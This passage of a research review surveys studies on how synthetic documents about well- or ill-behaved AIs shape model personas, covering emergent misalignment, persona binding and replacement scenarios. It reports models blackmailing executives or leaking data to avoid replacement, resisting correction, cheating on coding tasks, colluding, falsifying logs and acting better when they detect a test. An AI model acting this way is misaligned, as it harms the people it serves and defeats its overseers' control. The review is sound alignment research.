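| Unfiltered | Misaligned AIs, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Unfiltered | Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| Unfiltered | Misaligned AIs, after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Unfiltered | Aligned AIs, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Unfiltered | Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Unfiltered | Aligned AIs, after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
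| Filtered | Aligned AIs, throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% |

The main result is the drop from 45% to 9% when the documents about well-behaved AIs were present throughout. The drop also appeared on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

The unfiltered model's 45% is harder to interpret. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so its score may mean that it did not reliably predict either good or bad behaviour from an AI, not that web text had trained it to predict bad behaviour. The misalignment model's 51% is also close to guessing. Only the models given documents about misaligned AIs late in training chose the bad option clearly more than half the time.

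### Competition from the rest of the web

Filtering out the web's conflicting portrayals of AI made the planted documents about well-behaved AIs work only slightly better, so those portrayals had diluted their effect very little. The base model's misalignment rate was 4% with filtered web text and 9% with unfiltered text, and the difference disappeared after assistant training. Consistent portrayals in 1% of the training text were enough to determine how the model predicted an AI would behave, even with the conflicting text still in the corpus.

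This is some evidence that planted characters behave alike in isolation and among web text. However, the planted documents covered the test situations thousands of times, and few web pages describe an AI choosing its successor's loyalties, so little web text may have conflicted with the planted documents on those questions.

Two other sets of documents support this reading, because they resemble web text more closely and worked much less well. The researchers rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They also generated stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special token. They added each set to the midtraining of a filtered model. The rewritten novels reduced misalignment far less than the targeted documents did, even though they came to about 880 million tokens and the targeted documents to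 500 million. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may not be able to infer from a character's kindness in a story how it would act in a crisis. They also acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked largely because they resemble the test.

### What survives assistant training

All the models then went through the same assistant training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the alignment model still chose the misaligned action far less often than the unfiltered model (9% of the time versus 34%). Most of the differences on the darker personality traits disappeared.

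A model can get a similar score without planted documents. Tice and colleagues tested OLMo-3 7B, a public model of about the same size, for comparison. With no system prompt, it chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, close to the alignment model's 13%. It had far more thorough training than the experimental models, including a reinforcement learning stage that they lacked.

The effect of documents about misaligned AIs depended on when they were added. When they were present throughout pretraining, the finished assistant's misalignment rate was 27%, compared with 35% for the unfiltered one. When they were added only late, the rate was about 45%. The idea that each bad AI in the text simply strengthens the villain character can't explain both results. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if it has long had a clear representation of it. They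 have no explanation for why the misalignment model's rate fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

Each version was trained only once, and the error estimates cover only variation in the wording of the questions, so some of these irregularities may be due to chance. The models are also small. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary experiments with the same kind of documents in a model similar to o4-mini.

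### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on three datasets, one each on medicine, finance and extreme sports, in which an assistant gives subtly harmful advice in response to innocent requests. They then asked the models the questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen for GPT-4o, and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

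All four models became emergently misaligned after training on each of the three datasets. The rates varied, but no model was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on risky financial advice, the alignment model said that as ruler of the world it would impose absolute censorship. The models also chose the misaligned action much more often on Tice and colleagues' own two-option questions. O'Brien, a co-author, has since described follow-up work aimed at making personas withstand fine-tuning that inadvertently favours misaligned personas.

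Persona selection can explain why a large change in the model's default behaviour gave so little protection. Suppose that, in the earlier example with two distinct characters, planted documents had cut the villain's starting probability from 1% to 0.1%. Reaching 99% would then take three examples of bad code instead of two. If the characters overlapped, it would take about twenty-three instead of eighteen. Planted documents that only lower the villain's starting probability therefore delay the change by a few examples, and fine-tuning datasets contain many more examples than that.

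A corpus could offer lasting protection if it changed which character best explains the bad advice. It would have to describe an AI that gives reckless financial tips but is otherwise decent, like the careless coder who has no interest in power. The documents about well-behaved AIs don't include such a character. A later experiment, which Young reports on LessWrong, comes closer. He and his colleagues midtrained a much larger model on documents that describe AIs as misaligned in a special mode, marked by its own token, and aligned otherwise. This let them limit where misalignment spread.

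The filtered model's failure is just as informative, because its pretraining text contained very little about evil AIs. If emergent misalignment required science fiction about murderous computers, removing it from the text should have helped. If the model drew on bad characters at all, they were probably human, since quacks, swindlers and daredevils remained in the text. The failure fits the finding in *Story Imprinting* that human characters can shape the Assistant, but it also fits the rival view that fine-tuning strengthens a general trait. However, the keyword filter may have missed some text about AI, and the conversations used for assistant training may have reintroduced some.

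The experiment could have missed a difference in how quickly models became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task, and that stopping early often avoids it. Tice and colleagues report the outcome at the end of fine-tuning, when a model that became misaligned later would look the same as one that became misaligned sooner.

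Pretraining seems to affect how far misalignment spreads in one artificial setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on synthetic tasks that each have an aligned and a misaligned version. It then trained them to produce the aligned version, and finally trained them on the misaligned version of one task in one domain. For a task that was hard to learn, a larger share of misaligned data in pretraining made the misalignment spread further, raising the ratio of broad to local misalignment from about 0.20 to 0.37. The final stage was only eight training steps, so a model's starting point may have influenced the result more than it would after longer fine-tuning.

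### A speaker who comments on the web

In Tice and colleagues' documents, somebody else usually describes the AIs. Minder and colleagues instead had their planted character speak for itself. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, privacy and the use of power. They then gave a generator model the constitution and the opening of a web document, and it wrote a first-person reflection on the text, often citing an article by number. The reflections average 53 tokens.

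The reflections appear in every document that a classifier marked as harmful and in an equal amount of ordinary text. Each starts at a random point in its document, after a special marker that signals a change of speaker. The model can't use the reflection when it predicts the rest of the document, so the original text continues as if the reflection weren't there. The persona therefore adds a voice to the web's characters without replacing any of them. This voice is exceptionally consistent and recurs in about a tenth of the documents.

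To find out whether timing matters, Minder and colleagues compared a model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining with one trained on them only at the end. They also trained models with both treatments and with neither. They did this at two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and then gave all the models the same fine-tuning.

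The clearest difference was in moral dilemmas where an AI can choose a risky action such as deceiving people, which were written for another study. At the larger size, the model with reflections from the start chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections, but at the smaller size the gap was only about 4 points. Late reflections were hardly better than no reflections. The two larger models with reflections from the start also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

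The advantage didn't hold on every test. In dilemmas about whether an AI resists correction by humans, the model without reflections behaved best. Late reflections made a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals, at least as well as early ones did.

The gap grew from 4 to 19 points, which suggests that small experiments may underestimate what a planted persona can do. But this comparison covers only two model sizes, with one training run for each version. The larger models also had a different architecture, five times as much text and about five times as many reflections, so it isn't clear which of these differences produced the larger gap.

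### Persona binding

A persona that comments on web pages is not automatically connected to the Assistant. Assistant training attaches the Assistant to the persona installed earlier, a step that Minder and colleagues call persona binding. In their standard procedure, the generator that wrote the reflections also writes the Assistant's replies under the same constitution, and each reply includes a first-person reflection that expresses the persona.

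They tested this step by keeping the users' prompts but replacing the replies with the original ones from public datasets. The planted persona was still in the model, but this fine-tuning did not elicit it. The larger model lost the advantage the persona had given it in the dilemmas. Jailbreaks also succeeded more often, with the rate rising from 12% to 39% for the model that had reflections both early and late.

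The theory of selection predicts something like this. Almost any helpful writer on the web could have produced the original replies, but reflections in the style of the constitution point to one speaker, just as mentions of the state of the tide point to Tamsin.

The persona had little visible effect before assistant training. The larger model with reflections from the start chose risky actions 2.8 points less often than the model without them, and assistant training widened the gap to 18.2 points. On questions about the constitution, the model with reflections scored 52.1% before assistant training and the model without them scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. After assistant training, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. The researchers had to ask base models the questions in a different format, so only the gaps between the models are comparable before and after assistant training.

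Tice and colleagues found the opposite pattern, where the effect was large in the base model and assistant training reduced it. This is probably because their test began by telling the model that it was an AI, the same label their documents used in describing what AIs do. Minder and colleagues instead gave their base models the dilemmas as plain text, with nothing to show that the speaker who writes the reflections should answer.

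Another experiment by Minder and colleagues is similar to the test proposed for Tamsin. They removed every reply that cited a particular article of the constitution from the fine-tuning data, trained the model on the rest, and then gave it prompts that called for that article. The model with reflections from the start still cited the article, on average, 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the model without reflections never cited it. Training the Assistant on some of the persona's habits had therefore brought back another habit that the model could only have learned in pretraining.

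The 21% result is a partial recovery of the character, and a model can cite an article without acting on it. The result is still good evidence for selection, because a general trait such as kindness would not enable a model to give the number of an article it had never seen.

It is less certain which cues the model uses to recognise the persona. The reflections and the matching replies come from the same generator and share a style as well as values. Swapping the special marker for an ordinary one during assistant training made little difference, so the marker is probably not essential. The researchers also put facts about the persona's identity, including the name Cato, into about a tenth of the reflections and some of the replies, for a separate test they later dropped. A shared name might make binding easier, as it did for Pangolin, but they report no comparison without it.

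### Resistance to harmless fine-tuning

Both teams found that a planted character can survive later training unrelated to values. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their assistants on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and misalignment rates stayed about the same. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models then did worse on the dilemmas and the constitution, but those with reflections from the start kept their lead. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original assistant training restored most of what the models had lost.

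Values also persisted after a more direct attack, in which Minder and colleagues removed the internal direction that governs refusals. Every model became easy to jailbreak, but the models with early reflections still made better choices than the others. Refusing requests and choosing well in dilemmas evidently depend on partly separate mechanisms.

None of these tests gives the model evidence that the Assistant is someone else. Chemistry lessons are compatible with nearly any character, but reckless financial advice isn't, so the results don't conflict with the emergent misalignment in Tice and colleagues' models. A bound persona might still resist bad advice better than general descriptions of good AIs do. Fine-tuning Minder and colleagues' models on the same three datasets would test this directly.

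### Timing, volume and format

The two studies seem to disagree about when to plant a character. In Minder and colleagues' study, only early reflections changed the model's choices in the dilemmas. In Tice and colleagues' study, documents about well-behaved AIs had the largest effect on the base model when they were added after midtraining. After assistant training, these late documents worked nearly as well as early ones.

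In Tice and colleagues' comparison, the models that got documents throughout had about eleven times as many as those that got them late, but were trained on most of them long before the test. After assistant training, documents added at the very end worked better than the same quantity spread through midtraining (15% compared with 24%), so the order of the results doesn't follow volume or recency alone.

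Minder and colleagues controlled volume more carefully, training their early and late models to predict exactly the same tokens. But the early model learned to predict the documents and reflections together, while the late stage trained the model to predict only the reflections, with the documents as context. In an experiment at the smaller size, the researchers kept the reflections throughout pretraining but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents around them, and its score on the constitution fell close to that of a model with no reflections. Some of the apparent advantage of starting early may therefore come from learning the persona and the web text together. Another difference is that the late stage took nearly three times as many training steps as the ordinary stage it replaced.

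It is also unclear how much point of view matters. Rewriting the reflections in the third person removed most of their benefit for following the constitution, at least at the smaller size. But Tice and colleagues got their large effect from documents that mostly describe AIs from the outside. Those documents closely matched the test situations, which may have made up for the lack of a first-person speaker.

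Neither team varied how consistent the planted character was. Tice and colleagues trained separate models on good and bad AIs but none on a mixture of the two, and all of Minder and colleagues' reflections follow one constitution. Researchers could adapt the experiment proposed for Tamsin, which varies the proportions of conflicting documents, by giving the persona two conflicting constitutions. If binding failed well before the proportions became equal, the web's blurred picture of AI would be a poor source for a stable Assistant, even though a consistent speaker can remain distinct among half a billion web documents.

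## Adding consistent documents to large models after pretraining

Both pretraining studies used small models, and the researchers could mix the planted text with the web text during training. Developers of large models are more likely to add documents after pretraining, because a failed attempt then costs less.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere trained large models on consistent synthetic documents after pretraining. Some reported very large drops in misbehaviour, while others found almost no effect on tests that didn't resemble the documents. One reason for the difference may be that the documents have less effect on behaviour by themselves than on what a model learns from later fine-tuning.

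### Identical fine-tuning after different documents

The clearest case of documents steering later fine-tuning comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote two model specs, which are documents describing how a developer wants a model to behave. Both specs contain the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explains them by a belief that things should be affordable and the other by a fondness for American culture. The researchers generated synthetic documents about each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open base model, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

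The first copy later preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations about cheese could have come from either a thrifty speaker or a patriotic one, just as bad code could come from either the careless coder or the tyrant, so the difference between the copies came from the documents.

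Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six open models with less consistent results. They point out that documents about American values might make a model more pro-American whatever fine-tuning follows. To find out whether the documents also change what the model learns from the cheese conversations, they calculated this for each trait score T:

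T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

A positive result means that the combined effect of the documents and the cheese conversations is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 (−0.08 to 0.00) | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) |
| Gemma | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) |
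| OLMo | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Qwen | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.02) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.26) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Granite | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |

Six of the twelve results are clearly positive, and Gemma's for pro-American values is only just above zero. The model with the largest effect for affordability shows none for pro-American values, while Llama shows the largest effect for pro-American values and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each version once and didn't have all the original data or scoring code, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four training runs. Even so, documents don't seem to steer fine-tuning reliably in models of this size.

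### Models that face replacement

Several of these studies use a more serious test from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. The model works as a company's email agent and reads in the emails that the company may replace it. It can then try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or blackmailing an executive about an affair. The scenarios are simulations, and Anthropic reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use. Models misbehaved less when they stated that they were being tested.

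For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained two open Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations in which the Assistant follows it. The average misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included the Assistant's reasoning reduced the rate to 48% in Qwen2.5 and 14% in Qwen3.

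The documents therefore made a big difference in the older model and a smaller one in the newer model. Models trained on the documents also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning conversations to reach the same rate. However, with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3's rate came close to zero without any documents. According to a LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, the models in these tests had already been through assistant training, unlike the base models in the cheese experiment. So the documents must have changed an Assistant that already existed.

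Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models. They generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to a model spec, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. After training on these, the model's only further training was on a general set of conversations to make it usable as a chatbot. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents.

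Adding about 12,000 stories that narrate how the AI sets boundaries or stays calm lowered the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. This is the best evidence that documents can change a large model's behaviour without fine-tuning designed to bring the character out. Kutasov and colleagues think the psychological content matters, but acknowledge that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work as well.

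The new character wasn't fully attached to the Assistant. The model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. Persona binding, the step that Minder and colleagues found they needed, seems to have been incomplete.

The right kind of conversation can be far more efficient than documents. In Claude Sonnet 4, 30 million tokens of conversations that closely resembled the tests, with the Assistant declining to misbehave, reduced average misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the Assistant also discussed its values in such conversations, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to users with ethical dilemmas of their own reduced the rate to about 1%. These figures are averages over three tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the blackmail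 rates.

### Whether stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail

Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail attracted more attention than the remedy. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner (2026) reports the same claim for Euronews in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*.

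Kutasov and colleagues describe the reasoning in more detail. They considered three possible causes:

- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- Training for other skills had generalised badly.
- Safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat and had left a gap for agents that use tools. In that gap, Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

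They now favour the last of these, and think the model most likely learned its expectations from science fiction.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the name, leaving worse behaviour under other names. A model that had only had pretraining and some general conversations also had a blackmail rate above 60%, so reinforcement learning wasn't needed to produce the behaviour. Both results point towards pretraining, but neither shows which texts were responsible. Blackmailers in thrillers are mostly human, and *Story Imprinting* found that human characters can influence the Assistant too.

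The success of the admirable stories is weaker evidence about what caused the misalignment than it seems, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Reinforcement learning on harmlessness also reduced misalignment in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, and Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that training hadn't caused the problem. But they used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so the result is little evidence about whether training for coding or other skills could have caused it.

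Kutasov and colleagues didn't pretrain a Claude model without stories about evil AIs, which would test the claim directly. Tice and colleagues did something similar with a much smaller model, and after assistant training the filtered version scored only about four points better on their questions. Kutasov and colleagues also don't report a comparison with stories about badly behaved AIs, which would show whether the characters' goodness matters or whether any text about AI ethics would help.

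### Documents about good and bad AIs

OpenAI made that comparison, and the results fit poorly with the idea that a model adopts whatever character its documents describe. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. The third had no extra documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

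The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' two-option questions, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the good option much more often. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are slightly less like the documents.

In conversation, the versions no longer ranked in that order. OpenAI's seven tests covered compliance with its model spec, deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT conversations, difficult trade-offs involving human wellbeing, emergent misalignment, blackmail, sabotage of oversight, and questions about the model's own goals. The versions trained on documents about good and bad AIs scored about the same on five tests. The version trained on bad AIs did better on the wellbeing test, and the version trained on good AIs did better on blackmail. Both scored at least as well as the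 version without documents on every test.

In the last set of tests, the models were given tasks. Some offered opportunities to break rules covertly, and others were coding problems that the models could only pass by cheating. The average scores of the three versions didn't differ significantly. The version trained on good AIs was the best at not colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but the worst at verifying a long document. Further reinforcement learning generally changed the scores more than the documents did.

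OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient, so the model learns good behaviour more efficiently from later training. If so, some of Anthropic's improvement might have the same cause. But the two companies' results conflict less than they appear to, because blackmail was Anthropic's main test and one of the few where OpenAI's documents about good AIs had an advantage.

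The later training may explain much of the remaining difference. Tice and colleagues' documents describe many invented AIs, and nothing in OpenAI's mathematics and coding exercises would have linked the Assistant to the good ones. Anthropic's documents partly made that link already by describing Claude by name. OpenAI calls its results preliminary and lists other possibilities: 340 million tokens may be too few, another kind of document might work better, and documents might have more effect earlier in pretraining. OpenAI also didn't check whether the documents made the models better at recognising tests, which could improve their scores without improving their behaviour.

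### Which documents work best

Explaining a rule seems to help a model apply it properly. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, expanded them into detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced misalignment more than the bare rules did.

The explanations worked better against one fault, in which models reinterpret a safety rule to justify harm. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases and Qwen3 in 6%. Subrules lowered the rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations to 2% and 0%. This may be because explanations connect the rules, so that evidence for one trait of the character also supports the others.

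However, asserting such connections may not be the best way to create them. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' documents claimed that AIs that follow the constitution in one respect also follow it in others. Imitations of web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and open-ended discussions of the constitution worked better than these. Their writers could criticise the constitution, but any behaviour they attributed to Claude had to agree with it. A character can evidently remain consistent even when people in the corpus disagree about whether they like the character.

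McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind tried a similar approach with Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. From a list of positive traits, they generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers in which Gemini shows those traits. They also generated conversations in which the Assistant shows them when users ask for difficult advice. They tested whether the model would endorse a user's delusions, break rules to meet a target, do harm to avoid replacement, or abandon a trait over five turns of pressure from another model.

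Fine-tuning on the conversations produced mild to significant improvements on all four tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the effect of the conversations, and general abilities hardly changed. But the documents were much better than the conversations at teaching the model to list the values it was supposed to have. Early versions could name the traits without reliably showing them, so a model's description of its character is poor evidence that it has adopted that character.

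The researchers needed weeks to get any benefit from the documents, partly because a synthetic corpus is consistent in ways nobody intends. The conversations had many examples of the Assistant asking sensible questions, and from these the model learned to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?". In many early documents, a character was annoyed with Gemini and then realised that it had been right, which the researchers think gave the model a confusing signal. They got better results with a longer document that explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, but they didn't test this change separately.

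### Changing what bad behaviour implies

Documents can also target one link between traits, such as the link between cheating and malice, and leave the rest of the character alone. According to a summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models become emergently misaligned when they learn reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in Anthropic's production training environments. Persona selection explains this the same way it explains the insecure code result.

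A developer who can't prevent the cheating could try to make it weaker evidence of a bad character. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, much like a user's explicit request for insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this method, and Golechha and colleagues also tried it, but the latter acknowledge that low misalignment rates and wide error bars make their results hard to interpret.

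In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to establish the excuse before fine-tuning. This is the experiment that Young described on LessWrong. The special mode is a quarantine mode, marked by an invented word. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents that attribute AIs' bad behaviour to this mode, along with the same amount of ordinary pretraining text. After general assistant training, they fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt stating that it was in quarantine mode.

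When tested without the prompt, the model trained on the documents gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompts but not the documents. Its average misalignment rate on six broader tests was 17%, compared with 41% for the model without the documents. Harmless habits in the same training data, such as answering in German, still spread to other situations. Documents about deception or misuse also helped, even though they weren't about giving advice.

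The result fits the formula for selection, because bad advice is weak evidence of a villain when the mode calls for bad advice. But the method didn't work robustly in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts resembling the training prompt brought some of the misalignment back even without the invented word. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing harmful advice and about as good at preventing broader misalignment.

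### When fine-tuning disagrees with the documents

A small amount of contrary fine-tuning can undo the effect of many documents. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another describes clerks who always maximise profit. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 decisions for which both kinds of clerk would choose the same crew.

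When the charter and profit later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with decisions that went against the documents. With these replacements, the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second maximised profit 46% of the time. The first copy's answers still discussed the charter accurately and stated a preference for it about as often with the replacements as without them.

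The 2% figure makes this result seem more surprising than it is. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well, so they favour neither, and the 164 that could distinguish the motives all favoured the same one. If each of those 164 multiplied the odds of a profit-seeking clerk by only 1.1, together they would multiply the odds by about six million. As with Tice and colleagues' models, documents that only set the starting odds couldn't outweigh that.

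Li and colleagues' documents about self-preservation gave more protection, though still limited. Baines and colleagues rebuilt that experiment and replaced some of the good fine-tuning conversations with bad ones. With the documents, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the conversations were bad, and to 67% when 20% were. Without the documents, the rate was already 65% when 2% of the conversations were bad. Qwen3 was more robust and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the conversations were bad.

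Baines and colleagues also ran the kind of test proposed for Tamsin, fine-tuning models on some of a character's habits and looking for the rest. Their fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, while the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without worked examples.

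The result was worse in a second setting, where the documents described Python 4, a fictional programming language with rules such as ending each line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning the models on four of the rules made them less likely to follow four others that they had learned from the documents. This shows that teaching part of a consistent description can suppress the rest, though it may have little bearing on personas because a programming language isn't a character.

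The kind of later training also matters. In a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous decisions, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on them. In a version that reasons before answering, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but then chose the cheaper crew. Kutasov and colleagues found that their documents' effect survived reinforcement learning, but their training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also described. Baines and colleagues' rewards favoured neither motive, and OpenAI's were for mathematics, coding and reasoning.

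In most of these studies, the documents seem to steer later training more than they replace it. The main exception is Anthropic's reduction in blackmail, which took a corpus of more than 300 million tokens about a character who shares the finished model's name. Even then, the base model first needed training on general conversations to become a chatbot. The web's stories about AI seldom have the advantage of a character who shares the model's name.

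## Tracing misaligned personas back to web text

Anthropic attributes its models' attempts at blackmail to stories about evil AI, a claim about both what the training text contains and what the models learned from it. Researchers can check this by measuring how the web portrays AI, or by starting with a misaligned model and looking for web pages that its bad characters resemble.

### How the web portrays AI

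Tice and colleagues come closest to counting how much text there is about AI. Their deliberately broad keyword list removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, or about 46 billion tokens, which is roughly nine times the amount of synthetic text they planted during pretraining. But much of the removed text is hardly about AI. The list flagged any document with the name of a film computer, an AI company or a technical term such as "transformer". It also flagged documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a word classed as negative, such as "dangerous", "goals" or "consciousness". One flagged document reports on a public meeting about military ethics and mentions a robot that looks for land mines.

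Most of the flagged documents were flagged for containing both an AI word and a negative word. This doesn't show that web text about AI is mostly negative, since the researchers had no matching list of positive words. They describe natural examples of well-behaved AI as rare among 529 hand-labelled documents, but those came mainly from web pages with science fiction terms and from collections of writing about AI safety, where well-behaved AIs are likely to be scarce.

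Studies of the news measure tone more directly. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for benefits such as better healthcare. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites evidence that the newspaper's coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Later studies found that news coverage was becoming more negative, especially in North America. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American stories emphasise caution more than innovation or collaboration, and warns against mistaking this for a global consensus. A content analysis described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that Chinese state-aligned media hardly mention risks. The findings may differ partly because of the studies' methods,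 which *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) considers hard to compare.

The evidence about fiction is weaker. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* quotes Cave and colleagues, who see "a tendency towards utopian or dystopian extremes" in the English-speaking West. This is a judgment about prominent stories, not a count. Cave and colleagues also surveyed people in the UK about eight common narratives and found that most caused more concern than excitement, but that measures people's reactions to the narratives.

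Researchers have found, from rough measurements, that text about AI is plentiful and that the tone of news varies by place and period. It is still an assumption that fiction, or the web as a whole, mostly shows evil AIs, and that portrayals of AI contradict each other trait by trait. A hopeful article about medical AI and a warning about autonomous weapons differ in tone, but they needn't disagree about any character. Applying Bayes' rule over characters requires knowing how often traits occur together, such as how many of the courteous AIs in web text are also treacherous, and none of these studies counted that.

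### How researchers find persona features

The other approach starts with the model's internals. Wang and colleagues found their persona features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active at any one token. Because so few are active at once, people can often tell what a feature corresponds to by reading the text that activates it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text, because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining.

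They then narrowed down the features in four steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They read the web pages and chatbot conversations that activated those ten most.

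The strongest of the ten features is the "toxic persona" feature, which represents morally questionable characters. Several others represent sarcasm, and the rest include features for conflict in fan fiction, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. None of their labels mention AI or robots. In conversations, though, the toxic persona feature responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a character.

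A web page can activate this feature without expressing approval of bad people. One of the pages that activate it most strongly is a news report about an Australian ceremony that names and shames the year's most sexist remarks. The feature seems to respond to the remarks themselves, regardless of what the reporter or the organisers think of them.

The features also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while strengthening a sarcasm feature made it give wrong answers. Fine-tuning on obviously bad advice tended to activate sarcasm features, and fine-tuning on subtly bad advice tended to activate an understatement feature. No fine-tuned model showed the same mix of misbehaviour that strengthening any single feature produced. If each feature corresponds to a character, the misaligned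 Assistant looks more like a blend of characters than a single one.

### Persona features in four open models

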